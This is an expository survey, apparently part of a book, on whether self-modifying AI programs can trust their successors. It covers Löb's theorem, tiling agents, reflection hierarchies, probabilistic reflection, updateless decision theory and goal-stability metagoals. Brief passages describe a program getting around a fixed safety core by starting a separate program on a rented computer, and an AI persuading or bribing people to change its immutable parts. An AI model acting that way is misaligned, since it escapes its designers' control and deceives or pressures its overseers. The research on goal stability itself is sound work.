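The Gödel machine can derive a contradiction without adding any statement of trust. Schmidhuber does not describe this failure, but it follows from the design. Suppose a false environment axiom implies that a certain input bit will be 1 at step 5,000, and the bit turns out to be 0. The state2theorem instruction, which turns memory readings into theorems, adds "the bit is 0 at step 5,000" to the proof. This theorem contradicts the axiom, which makes every target theorem provable.

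A hardware fault can have the same effect. The machine can sometimes use the hardware axioms and initial state axioms to calculate what a memory cell should contain. If a stray particle has flipped the bit in that cell, the value read from it will contradict the calculation.

The contradiction may be temporary, because the machine clears its current proof before it tries the next proof technique. A later technique can derive the contradiction again only if the conflicting value, or a record of it, is still in memory. But while the value is there, the machine may well find the contradiction before it finds a real improvement. Schmidhuber's initial searcher can give more time to shorter proof techniques, and once a proof contains a contradiction, it takes only a few more lines to prove any target theorem. The rewrite would be whatever string the technique had written into *switchprog*, which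 might be meaningless.

No reading can contradict the reward axiom for "11", because the axiom sets what the input is worth without predicting when it will arrive. Unlike a false prediction, which can make every statement provable by contradicting a reading, a badly chosen reward can go on causing harm without any contradiction.

### Why logic has no small errors

Logic has no measure of how far an axiom is from the truth. If an axiom implies that a thermometer will read exactly 20 degrees, a reading of 20.001 contradicts it as completely as a reading of 500. But a wildly false axiom does no damage unless a proof that leads to a rewrite depends on it.

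Designers can write a margin of error into the axiom, for instance by stating that the reading will be between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees. This weaker axiom is more likely to be true, but fewer results follow from it. Studying how a small error grows requires a numerical measure, such as lost reward. The mathematical models of agents include such a measure, but pure logic does not.

### Possible remedies

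In Schmidhuber's design, the machine can remove a false axiom only by rewriting itself, which requires proving a target theorem. The delete-theorem instruction only removes a line from the current proof to save memory, and the machine can call up the same axiom again. If the axioms are already inconsistent, the machine can prove the target theorem for any rewrite, including one that keeps the false axiom and discards a true one.

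The rule for withdrawing axioms would therefore have to work independently of the machine's proofs. For example, it might always give observations priority over environment axioms. After a sensor fault, this rule would discard a correct axiom and keep the faulty reading, because a contradiction shows that at least one premise is false but not which one. The rule also applies only once the machine has found a contradiction, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a set of axioms is consistent.

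Another option is to undo rewrites that turn out badly. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm periodically reversed self-modifications that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. It relied on measured results, so it could reverse a bad change even if the reasons had looked convincing. It would not help the robot at the doorframe, however, because the measured reward comes from the same misleading signal.

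A more radical remedy is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not prove everything. *Tiling Agents*, a draft discussed on the Alignment Forum, proposes building self-modifying agents on Graham Priest's paraconsistent logic LP, in which a sentence can be both true and false. If P is both, then "P or B" and "not P" can both hold even though B is only false. The explosion argument therefore fails at its last step, which infers B from those two sentences. The draft's author said that the system could also treat every sentence as equivalent to the statement that the sentence is true. Löb's theorem would then have to fail, but the author was unsure which step of its usual proof breaks down.

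LP blocks explosion but weakens reasoning, because "P" and "if P then B" do not always yield B. Strengthening "if … then" to restore this inference can bring explosion back through Curry's paradox. Let C be the sentence "if C then B". By definition, C implies "if C then B". Many logics let us merge the repeated condition, which leaves "if C then B". This is C itself, so C holds, and B follows whatever B is.

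An agent using such a logic might also prove both that an action achieves its goal and that it does not. One commenter considered requiring the agent to rule out the second conclusion before acting, but suspected that this would bring back many of the original difficulties. The author thought the requirement might work and should be part of the design. Another commenter asked when a proof that an action achieves the goal means that it really does, but nobody in the discussion answered.

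## Whether a program can prove that its successors' proofs are trustworthy

A program that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that follows the same rule, even if all its axioms are true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this Löbian obstacle in a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) presents the draft as an account of a key open problem in the institute's research. Some ways around the obstacle give the successors weaker axioms, one makes every version prove something false, and others change what the program has to prove before it acts.

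### The parent's criterion

The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has a goal G and a set of axioms T. Let b be the statement that the agent performs a certain action. The agent performs the action only if it has proved that the action leads to the goal:

T ⊢ b → G

Building a successor is just another action, so the parent needs a proof that building it leads to G. Suppose the successor will use the same rule and the same axioms. The parent might reason as follows:

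1. The successor's code shows that it performs an action b only if Prov_T(⌜b → G⌝).
2. The code also shows that the successor will perform some action.
3. Since b → G is provable, b → G is true.
4. The successor performs b, so G follows.

The third step uses the reflection principle. If the parent knew which action the successor would choose, it could try to prove b → G directly. But a successor is worth building mainly because it will find actions that the parent cannot foresee, so the parent needs one statement that covers them all:

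T ⊢ ∀b (Prov_T(⌜b → G⌝) → (b → G))

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular action only if it already proves b → G for that action. The parent could therefore approve the successor only if it could prove that every available action, even a foolish one, leads to the goal, in which case the successor's choice would hardly matter.

The same problem affects a program that only delegates proofs to another program. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A₀. The machine builds an assistant that reasons from the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved A₀. The machine can conclude that A₀ is provable, but not that A₀ is true, so it has to check every line of the proof, even though it has already established that the proof will pass.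 If the proof is too long to check, the machine can never perform the action, even when a short argument shows that the proof exists.

Weaver shows that it is not enough to make the easy repair of letting the machine take the same action when it proves "A₀ is provable" as when it proves A₀. The machine might prove "A₀ is true or A₀ is provable" without being able to prove either half, and then it has neither of the proofs that would permit the action.

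### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let F be a system that proves Prov(A) → A for some sentence A, where Prov means provability in F. Gödel's methods supply a sentence L for which F proves

L ↔ (Prov(L) → A)

The argument then has six steps, all of which F can carry out:

1. If L is provable, so is "Prov(L) → A", because F proves the two equivalent.
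2. If L is provable, so is "Prov(L)", because F can check the proof of L.
3. Together these give a proof of A. Therefore Prov(L) → Prov(A).
4. By assumption Prov(A) → A, so Prov(L) → A.
5. This is what L states, so F has proved L.
6. F can now prove Prov(L), and step 4 gives A.

The argument works for any sentence A, including 0 = 1, so a system that proves its whole reflection principle proves everything.

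### Giving the successor weaker axioms

A parent can approve a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. Let T+1 be T together with the reflection principle for T, in the form that allows variables, and let T+2 add the reflection principle for T+1. A parent that uses T+2 can approve a successor that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The program that uses T cannot approve another that uses T. If T is sound, every system built this way is also sound, so errors do not build up, but the program eventually runs out of levels.

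Starting at an infinite level delays the end of the chain but doesn't prevent it. The system T+ω, which combines all the finite levels, proves the reflection principle for each of them but not for itself, so its successor must use T+n for some particular number n. The parent can choose a million or a trillion for n, but only finitely many successors can follow. The same is true from any higher starting point, because each successor must use a smaller ordinal than its parent, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

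Each step down also makes some theorems unprovable. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule, and the player eventually wins whatever the strategy. For each particular height, PA proves that the player beats every hydra of that height, but it cannot prove the single statement covering all heights. PA+1 can, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height and that whatever PA proves is true.

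Set theory has a similar gap between proving each case and proving the general statement. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. It can even prove that it has such a proof for every finite set, but it cannot prove that ZFC as a whole is consistent. A parent that reasons in ZFC could rule out contradictions in a successor limited to finitely many of the axioms, but that successor could not use the others.

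*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains why a group of systems also cannot prove one another consistent in a circle. If each system proved the next one consistent and the last proved the first consistent, the first could combine these proofs to prove its own consistency.

### An endless line of successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use an infinite family of systems, T−0, T−1, T−2 and so on, so that the chain never runs out and no system includes its own reflection principle. In the simplest version, each T−n consists of T and the reflection principle for T−(n+1). Exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition, even though each theory is defined in terms of the next. Stiennon presents this result, by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

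These theories are inconsistent. T−0 proves that T−1 is consistent. It also proves that raising every index by one would turn a proof of a contradiction in T−0 into a proof of a contradiction in T−1. T−0 therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do.

To block the change of index, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff put a condition, ψ(n), in front of each reflection principle. It states that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice:

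T−n = T + [ψ(n) → the reflection principle for T−(n+1)]

If ZF is consistent, T can confirm ψ(n) for any particular n by decoding n and checking the result. Each system therefore proves the reflection principle for the next. But raising every index requires the general statement that ψ(n) holds for all n. If T is PA, for example, it cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent.

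Łełyk and Walsh use the same condition in their version of a construction by the logician Albert Visser, and their consistency argument carries over to this family:

1. Work in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n encodes a contradiction, and ψ(n) is false.
2. T−n therefore adds nothing to T. The system before it is equivalent to T+1, the one before that to T+2, and T−0 to T+n. ZF can prove that all of these are consistent.
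3. ZF has thus proved that if ZF is inconsistent, T−0 is consistent. Equivalently, if T−0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.
4. If T−0 really were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency. A consistent ZF cannot do that, so T−0 is consistent.

The later systems are also consistent, because each system proves that the next is consistent, and a consistent system cannot prove a false claim of consistency.

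The drawback is that T−0 proves a false theorem. If T−0 also had the axiom that ψ(n) holds for every n, raising the indices would work again and produce a contradiction. T−0 therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. It also proves that the line of successors will end, since the version at that n has only T to work with. For each particular version, however, T−0 proves that the line does not end there. As with the false halting statements discussed earlier, no finite test can expose this error. It could still affect the program's behavior. If someone offered the program a reward for finding a contradiction in ZF, it would have a valid proof that a long enough search would earn the reward.

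A cleverer condition would not remove the problem. Call a theory 2-consistent if it is compatible with every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a computer can check the condition for any given x and y. Łełyk and Walsh build on a theorem by Pakhomov and Walsh that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. The full reflection principle implies 2-consistency, so if each theory in an infinite computable sequence proves this principle for the next, every theory in the sequence has a false theorem. If any of them were 2-consistent, what it proved about the next would be true, and the same would hold for every later theory, giving a sequence that Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem rules out.

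Łełyk and Walsh construct infinite sequences of 2-consistent theories that no program can list. These sequences don't help if each version computes the next from its own code, because a program could then list the whole sequence.

### Settling for less trust

The theorem leaves room for weaker guarantees, and for some goals a weaker one is enough. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes joint work with Christiano from a workshop in December 2013. Their theories have nearly the same form as the T−n, but each proves only that the next is consistent:

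Tₙ = PA + [ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)]

Here ψ refers to ZFC instead of ZF. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound, and therefore consistent. These theories suit goals that forbid something, such as "do not destroy the world". Suppose the successor has proved that an action never leads to the world's destruction, but the action in fact destroys the world at time t. If the world is computable, the successor's axioms could also prove the destruction by a finite calculation, so they would be inconsistent, but the parent has already proved them consistent.

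Each theory in this line proves everything the next one proves and slightly more. The loss is small, since Fallenstein shows that after some point all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength. So for goals of this kind, a program can approve an unlimited line of successors without relying on a false axiom or on a theory weaker than PA.

A goal that requires something to happen eventually needs a successor that is Σ₁-sound, or equivalently 1-consistent, so that it proves no false halting statements. This is a stronger requirement than consistency. There are computable sequences of 1-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent. In Łełyk and Walsh's construction, the condition for version n involves a list of computations that a stronger system has proved will halt. Confirming the condition means running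 these computations until they halt, and the list grows with n. Later versions may therefore have to do much more checking before they can approve a successor.

### Safety for an unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein's other approach, parametric polymorphism, lets every version use exactly the same axioms. The system Tκ has an extra symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms do not specify. For every sentence φ it has the axiom

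κ > 0 → (Prov_Tκ(⌜φ⌝) → φ[κ−1])

where φ[κ−1] is φ with κ−1 in place of κ. A proof in Tκ therefore counts as evidence, but for a claim about a number that is smaller by one.

Suppose each version performs an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for κ steps. Because the successor follows this rule too, the parent can conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe for κ−1 steps. The parent can directly check the one step it takes to build the successor, so building it is safe for κ steps in total. If κ is 0, there are no steps in which anything could go wrong. The parent can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve the next version by the same argument.

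Tκ is also compatible with ordinary arithmetic. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true because their condition is false. Suppose that they are all true when κ is n. Any φ that Tκ proves is then true for κ = n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n+1. By induction, the axioms are true for every whole number κ. If T is sound, then Tκ, unlike T−0, proves no false statements about ordinary numbers.

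Someone outside the system can conclude that a proof of safety for κ steps establishes safety for any number of steps, but the program cannot, because its axioms allow κ to be 0. It is unclear what κ should represent for the program, or why a program built to keep the world safe should be designed around κ steps in particular. The method also fits prohibitions better than tasks, since a requirement to finish something within κ steps fails when κ is 0. Fallenstein and Kumar later implemented a form of polymorphism in HOL4.

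### Acting on assertible statements

Weaver replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence A is assertible, written □A, if it has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include A → □A but leave out the converse, □A → A, because adding it would amount to assuming that every justification is sound, including those that use the converse itself. The underlying logic is intuitionistic, so it has no general rule that either a sentence or its negation holds.

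Given a base system S, Weaver constructs a larger system S□ that proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Its axioms are assertible, and inferences from assertible lines yield assertible lines, so every line of every proof is assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because S□ derives □A ("A is assertible") from "A is provable", not A. Weaver then adds a "box rule", under which □A licenses any action that A licenses. This lets a machine act on its assistant's report that A is provable without rereading the proof.

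If S is sound, S□ never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency is not enough, as Weaver shows with the earlier example of PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". When S is this system, S□ is still consistent, but it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence then becomes assertible too, and the box rule licenses every action for which the machine has a criterion. Adding a reflection principle to these axioms would at least produce a contradiction, which someone might notice, whereas S□ produces none.

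Approving a successor is harder than trusting an assistant, because the parent has to endorse every judgment the successor might make. Weaver gives version i a number κᵢ and lets that version act if it can prove the goal with κᵢ boxes in front, where each box means "it is assertible that". The numbers satisfy κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. If version 2 acts on a proof with κ₂ boxes, version 1 can establish the goal with one more box, which gives it the κ₁ boxes it needs.

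An infinite list of ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing, so the κᵢ cannot all be ordinary numbers. Weaver acknowledges that the solution is nonstandard, suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution. Version 1 also proves only that it is assertible, many times over, that the goal will be achieved, not that the goal will be achieved.

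### Giving up a premise of Löb's theorem

Step 2 in the proof of Löb's theorem depends on F's ability to prove that it has proved something. The corresponding assumption about an agent's beliefs is positive introspection, which means that if the agent believes P, it believes that it believes P. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) proposes dropping this assumption.

Ahrenbach examines four standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, and shows that each becomes contradictory once agents can consider sentences about their own knowledge or beliefs. The two proposed replacements drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief, so an agent can, for example, believe something without believing that it believes it. They also drop the principle that an agent who does not believe P believes that it does not, since this would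 bring back positive introspection for belief. Dropping these principles lets the logics keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true.

A Gödel machine could not simply adopt this proposal. Any system with ordinary arithmetic can check its own proofs, so step 2 is a theorem and cannot be dropped like an axiom. The treatment of knowledge also faces the knower paradox, which arises from the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know the sentence, which is what the sentence states. But in Ahrenbach's logics the agent knows everything that the logic proves, so it does know the sentence. The derivation of this contradiction does not use positive introspection. Banning such sentences would avoid the contradiction, but Ahrenbach rejects that defense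 for the older logics. The argument does not affect the rules for belief, which do not require beliefs to be true.

An agent could also be ignorant of its own code. According to *Self-referential theories* (2020), a truthful machine that can do arithmetic and reason about itself cannot know both that it is truthful and what code it runs. Carlson proved that it can know that it is truthful and has some code, as long as it does not know which code. This does little to help a self-modifying program, which usually has to read its code to improve it. A Gödel machine, for example, has its initial code among its axioms.

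### The procrastination paradox

Even if every version can approve the next, the versions may never achieve their goal. Suppose the goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. Each version has a fixed time to search for a proof that the button will be pressed if it leaves the task to its successor. If it finds one, it leaves the button alone. Otherwise, it presses the button.

Version 1 proves that version 2 will either press the button or prove that a later version will. If version 1 has the reflection principle for version 2's axioms, it can conclude that the button will be pressed in either case, so it does nothing. Version 2 does the same with version 3, and so on forever, so no version presses the button, although every version has a valid proof that some version will.

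The family T−n shows how such a proof can exist without a contradiction. T−0 proves that ψ(n) fails for some n. The version at that n would have no reflection principle and would have to press the button itself. But no such version exists, because ZF is in fact consistent.

Sound axioms prevent this outcome, and so do axioms that are merely 1-consistent. "The button will be pressed" is a halting statement, so if no version ever pressed the button, version 1 would have proved a false halting statement, which is impossible with 1-consistent axioms. Some version must therefore run out of time before it finds a proof, and that version presses the button.

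One might object that no real machine can postpone a task forever. Schmidhuber's machine, for example, has a last time step, and the version running then has no successor to leave the task to. Discounting also removes the paradox. If pressing the button now is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies the value by a discount factor γ below 1, waiting is worth at most γ, so a version that chooses the higher value presses at once. A deadline without discounting is less safe, because the program may wait until the last moment to press the button, and a small error in its axioms about when the deadline falls could then make it miss the deadline.

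### Leaving the core alone

Perhaps the program never needs to prove that its proofs are true. Its designers could permanently fix the axioms, the checker and the criterion for action, and let the program rewrite everything else. Before approving a successor, the program would only have to verify that it contains the same core and cannot act without the core's approval. These are facts about code, and proving them does not require a reflection principle. The trust in the axioms comes from the designers. Weaver mentions a similar restriction, under which the second agent may think but not act, and notes that for a self-modifying machine this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

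Such a program could still improve a great deal. Its proof search can become arbitrarily sophisticated, because the core only has to check the resulting proofs. Many rewrites are also easy to justify by comparison with the old code. For example, to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, the program can prove that both always return the same list.

The main drawback is that the core can never improve. The program cannot adopt stronger axioms, a better criterion for action, or a faster checker. It also cannot use results whose shortest proofs are too long to check, even if it has a short proof that those proofs exist. How much this matters depends on how much of a program's eventual ability has to come from changes to the core, and none of the theorems settles that.

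A fixed core also controls only the machine it runs on. A capable program might rent another computer and start a separate program there. The rule about successors would have to cover that program too, so the core would need to recognize every action that amounts to building a successor. If it judged actions by their consequences instead, it would have to determine whether the new program's proofs can be trusted, and Löb's theorem would apply again. If the designers made a mistake in the core, no later version would be allowed to correct it.

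## Successors that reason with probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem limits what a program can prove about its successor, but the program could also approve a successor because the successor's choices will probably be good. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, a forum post, asks how far a program can trust itself in this weaker sense. Its example is an AI that considers replacing its reasoning with a random answer generator to save energy. To reject the change for the right reason, the AI needs some belief that its own reasoning is usually correct.

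The post expresses this belief as calibration. An AI considers itself calibrated about a sentence A if, for every p, it expects A to be true in a fraction p of the cases where it gives A probability p. For p = 1, this is the reflection principle, which leads back to Löb's theorem. The post raises the question of whether an AI could avoid this difficulty by allowing for an error of 0.01 in either direction.

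### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

According to Demski, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The proof fails at its second step, which relies on a system that has proved L also being able to prove that it has proved L. In the probabilistic version, a system that gives L a probability of at least 0.9 would have to be certain that it does. If the system knows its own probabilities only approximately, it can be certain only that the probability is at least some slightly lower figure, such as 0.8999. The proof needs the two figures to be the same, so even this small difference breaks it.

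A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem also has a direct counterexample. Suppose a system can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.9. It can then prove "if this system gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the condition is provably false. The theorem would imply that the system also proves 0 = 1, which it does not. An ordinary consistent system cannot prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

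### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a system of this kind, the work of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. A language cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but they showed that it can contain a symbol for its own probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability that the system actually gives to a sentence φ, and let P('φ') be the system's own expression for that number. For all rational numbers a and b, the scheme requires:

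if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The system is therefore certain of every open interval that contains its probability, but it need not know the exact value.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the scheme with a sentence, W: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

- If the system gave W a probability of 0.29, it would be certain that the figure was below 0.3. W states exactly this, so the system would have to give W probability 1.
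- If it gave W 0.31, it would be certain that the figure was above 0.3. W would then be false, and its probability would have to be 0.
- Only 0.3 is left. Every open interval around 0.3 includes numbers on both sides, so the scheme does not make the system certain that W is true or that it is false. It gives probability 0.3 to its figure being very slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or very slightly above.

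The system assigns probability 1 to the figure lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001. If it had to assign probability 1 to the exact figure, no probability for W would work. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the scheme for all sentences at once.

The theorem does not explain how to calculate these probabilities, and no program can do so exactly. A comment under Yudkowsky's post points out that no program can give a probability above ½ to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and below ½ to every sentence the theory refutes. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which reports joint work with Sam Eisenstat, partly fills this gap by showing that a program can approach suitable probabilities through an endless series of guesses. In general, though, the program cannot tell how close its current guesses are.

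A parent also needs one general statement covering everything a successor might do, and the scheme does not provide it. The 'sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 1" shows the problem. If its probability were below 1, the system would be certain of that and would give the sentence probability 1, which is a contradiction. The probability must therefore be 1, so the system is certain of a false sentence. The error is smaller than any positive number, but because of such sentences the system gives probability 0 to the general claim that it satisfies the scheme. Yudkowsky did not regard the Löbian obstacle as resolved. He first wanted a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

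The scheme also does not guarantee sensible choices. In an example from the comments, G is the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 0.1", whose probability must be 0.1. A program can take $5, or a gamble that pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. The gamble is worth $9, but the scheme puts no useful limit on beliefs about actions that the program is certain it will not take. The program can therefore be certain that it will take the $5 and also believe that G would probably be true if it gambled. Under that belief, the gamble is worth less than $5, so the program takes the $5.

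Unlike a Gödel machine, a system that reasons with probabilities can accept new axioms because they have worked well. Another commenter noted that mathematicians accept strong axioms partly for this reason, and suggested that a self-improving AI should be able to do the same. Later versions could then reason with axioms that the first version could not prove consistent. However, a good record would not prove the axioms true or even consistent, since a contradiction could still turn up later.

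### Trust that survives noise

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post disliked the scheme's inexactness. One defender accepted an "epsilon of error" and likened this to how programmers avoid exact comparisons between decimal numbers. Another commenter observed that every program runs on physical hardware, where some change is inevitable. A third asked whether Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, should also refuse eggs, because the body can turn their cholesterol into testosterone, which may affect aggression.

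No physical machine can be perfectly certain about its successor, so any workable method of trusting one has to tolerate a little noise. But noise that is harmless in one rewrite may add up to something harmful over a million. The error in Christiano's scheme is smaller than any positive number, even when added up a billion times, whereas hardware faults and computable approximations have errors of ordinary size. If each version overestimates the next by one in a million, the total after a million rewrites can be as large as 1, the whole range of a probability. Errors in the same direction are plausible because, as a comment on *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* points out, a thinker that overrates one piece of evidence will probably overrate similar evidence too.

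### Agents that have no reason to rewrite themselves

*Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, examines when an agent that maximizes expected utility and does not need proofs would prefer to modify itself.

Many ordinary agents would want to rewrite themselves. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once an agent has seen heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that updates its beliefs in the usual way refuses. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = $45, so the agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

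Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive. A UDT agent judges every choice by its prior, the beliefs it held before it observed anything. Let p be the prior, u the utility function, and a policy a rule that assigns an action to each observation. There are two versions:

- **UDT 1.1** chooses the whole policy π that maximizes E_p(u | I follow π).
- **UDT 1.0** chooses, for each observation o, the action a that maximizes E_p(u | I do a when I observe o).

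UDT 1.0 is more realistic than UDT 1.1 because no powerful agent can work out its entire policy in advance. However, an agent using UDT 1.0 may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a green button and a red one, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is red is above ⅔, it does better by choosing red, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. It would gain by rewriting itself to use UDT 1.1.

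In the formal model, a self-modifying action fixes what the agent will do after certain other observations. Each one has a harmless twin that looks the same from outside, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. Four theorems give conditions under which the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself:

| Theorem | Decision rule | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UDT 1.1 | Utility depends only on outward behavior |
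| 2 | UDT 1.0 | As in Theorem 1, and every action of an equally good or better policy also looks at least as good by itself |
| 3 | UDT 1.0 | A self-modification is worth the same as its twin plus the action it forces; it forces only one action, which is not another self-modification; the agent knows that it uses UDT 1.0, expects its choices to fit together, and expects its later choice to be as valuable as the best one |
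| 4 | UDT 1.0 | As in Theorem 3, with different conditions on how choices fit together and on the value of later choices |

Theorem 1 is almost immediate, since any self-modifying policy performs the same as a policy that behaves identically without modifying anything. Theorem 2 assumes most of its conclusion, and Demski and colleagues call its coordination assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

Theorem 3 comes closer to the original problem, because the parent does not have to know what its successor will do. If a rewrite would force the successor to take action x, it is worth the same as its twin combined with x, which is at most the value of the best available pair of actions. The parent expects the successor's own choice to achieve that maximum, so it gains nothing by forcing x. This expectation is the weak point of the argument. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your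 next chess move will be before you know the move.

All four theorems use the same prior, utility function and decision rule for parent and successor. No version has to weaken its axioms, as in the T−n family, or count down a number like κ. But the model assumes that every self-modification works exactly as intended, so it does not cover a rewrite that installs a bug. It also ignores the time and computing power that reasoning takes, so a rewrite that only makes the program reason faster has no value in the model, although this is one of the main reasons for a program to improve itself. The theorems also allow an agent to make a rewrite that scores the same as making no change.

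### When the shared assumptions are wrong

The proofs use the agent's prior to compare options, but they don't assume that the prior is accurate. A variation on the coin game shows how an inaccurate prior can hurt the agent. The coin now lands heads 99 percent of the time, but the agent doesn't know this. Its prior treats every bias as equally likely, and Omega shows it some practice flips before the game.

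A UDT 1.1 agent learns from practice flips if Omega predicts what it would do after the flips it actually saw. It pays only if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11, so after enough flips it refuses. But if the chance of the $100 reward depends on how likely the agent would be to pay across all the practice flips it might have seen, the agent ignores the evidence and always pays. By its prior, each game is worth $45, but it actually loses an average of $8.90 per game. No version of the agent has any reason to rewrite itself. The false belief stays the same size from one version to the next while the losses add up, so 1,000 successive versions that each play once lose about $8,900 in total.

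An error that enters later can become permanent in the same way. Tiling removes an agent's motive to change its goals deliberately, but it does not reverse accidental changes. Suppose a hardware fault alters the utility function of version 40. Version 39 would have had reason to prevent this, but it is no longer running. The theorems apply to version 40 with its altered function, so neither it nor its successors have reason to restore the old one. A second fault would add another change.

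Revising beliefs by thinking causes a different problem. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them through computation, but its earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary. An updateless agent that kept consulting them would rely on its worst judgments. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further coherence conditions could let the agent use its later beliefs when that is advantageous, but they have no theorem for this case.

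### Metagoals that limit goal change

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, accepts that a program's goals will change and tries to control the pace. A metagoal is a goal about how the other goals may change. Let Gₙ be the program's goals after n time intervals, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal for stability is

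d(Gₙ₊₁, Gₙ) < c · d(Gₙ, Gₙ₋₁), with c < 1

Each change must be at most c times the size of the one before, where c < 1. If this always holds, the total drift is bounded. For example, if the first change has size 1 and c = 0.9, the drift stays below 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, however many rewrites follow.

Goertzel does not expect the condition to hold perfectly. Random influences keep disturbing the goals, so the changes settle at a small, steady size instead of shrinking to zero. Changes of 0.01 can add up to 100 over 10,000 intervals if they all point the same way, or typically to about 1 if their directions are random. The metagoal compares each change only with the previous change, so it does not measure how far the goals have moved from where they started.

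Goertzel's argument for long-run stability uses the Contraction Mapping Theorem. If an operation always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads to the same fixed point from every start. Goertzel argues that the metagoal makes the program's evolution such a contraction on average, with probability distributions over the program's states as the points. But small successive changes within one program need not bring two different programs together. For example, two programs might have goals at 0 and 100 on some scale. If both goals move up by 1, then ½, then ¼, and so on, both programs satisfy the metagoal with c = 0.6, but their goals approach 2 and 102 and stay 100 apart.

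A true contraction would not preserve the original goals either. A program built to cure diseases and one built to win at chess would approach the same distribution of goals. To stay near its original goals, a program needs a correction toward those specific goals. If the correction removed a tenth of the accumulated drift in each interval and noise added at most 0.01, the drift would never exceed 0.1. But the correction would require a reliable copy of the original goals, and Goertzel doubts that any part of an advanced AI can stay immutable. The adaptable parts may work around the fixed part, or the AI may persuade or bribe someone to change it.

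A looser metagoal allows the goals to keep evolving, but by no more than k per interval. Goertzel combines this limit with conditions from Schauder's fixed-point theorem. The possible states must form a compact set (roughly, one that finitely many examples can approximate), averages of possible states must also be possible, and small changes in one state must cause only small changes in the next. The theorem then guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that the program will approach it. For example, when a disk is repeatedly turned by 90 degrees, its center stays fixed, but the other points circle the center without getting closer to it. Goertzel relies on the program's search for stable modifications to find the fixed point, and presents the argument as a sketch.

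If k is the only limit, drift can add up in each interval, reaching as much as 10 after 1,000 intervals if k is 0.01. Compactness limits the total drift, but that limit may be very high. Goertzel gives limited processors and energy as an example of what could make the set compact, but those constraints would still allow very different goals.

In the most flexible version, the program may also revise its measure of distance slightly each time. Suppose each revision shortens measured distances by 1 percent, and that a revision of this size is allowed. The same limit of 0.01 then permits real changes that grow by 1 percent per interval. After 1,000 intervals, the total change could reach about 21,000 instead of 10, unless the goals reach the edge of the permitted set first.

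## How small errors in knowledge and in choice grow over time

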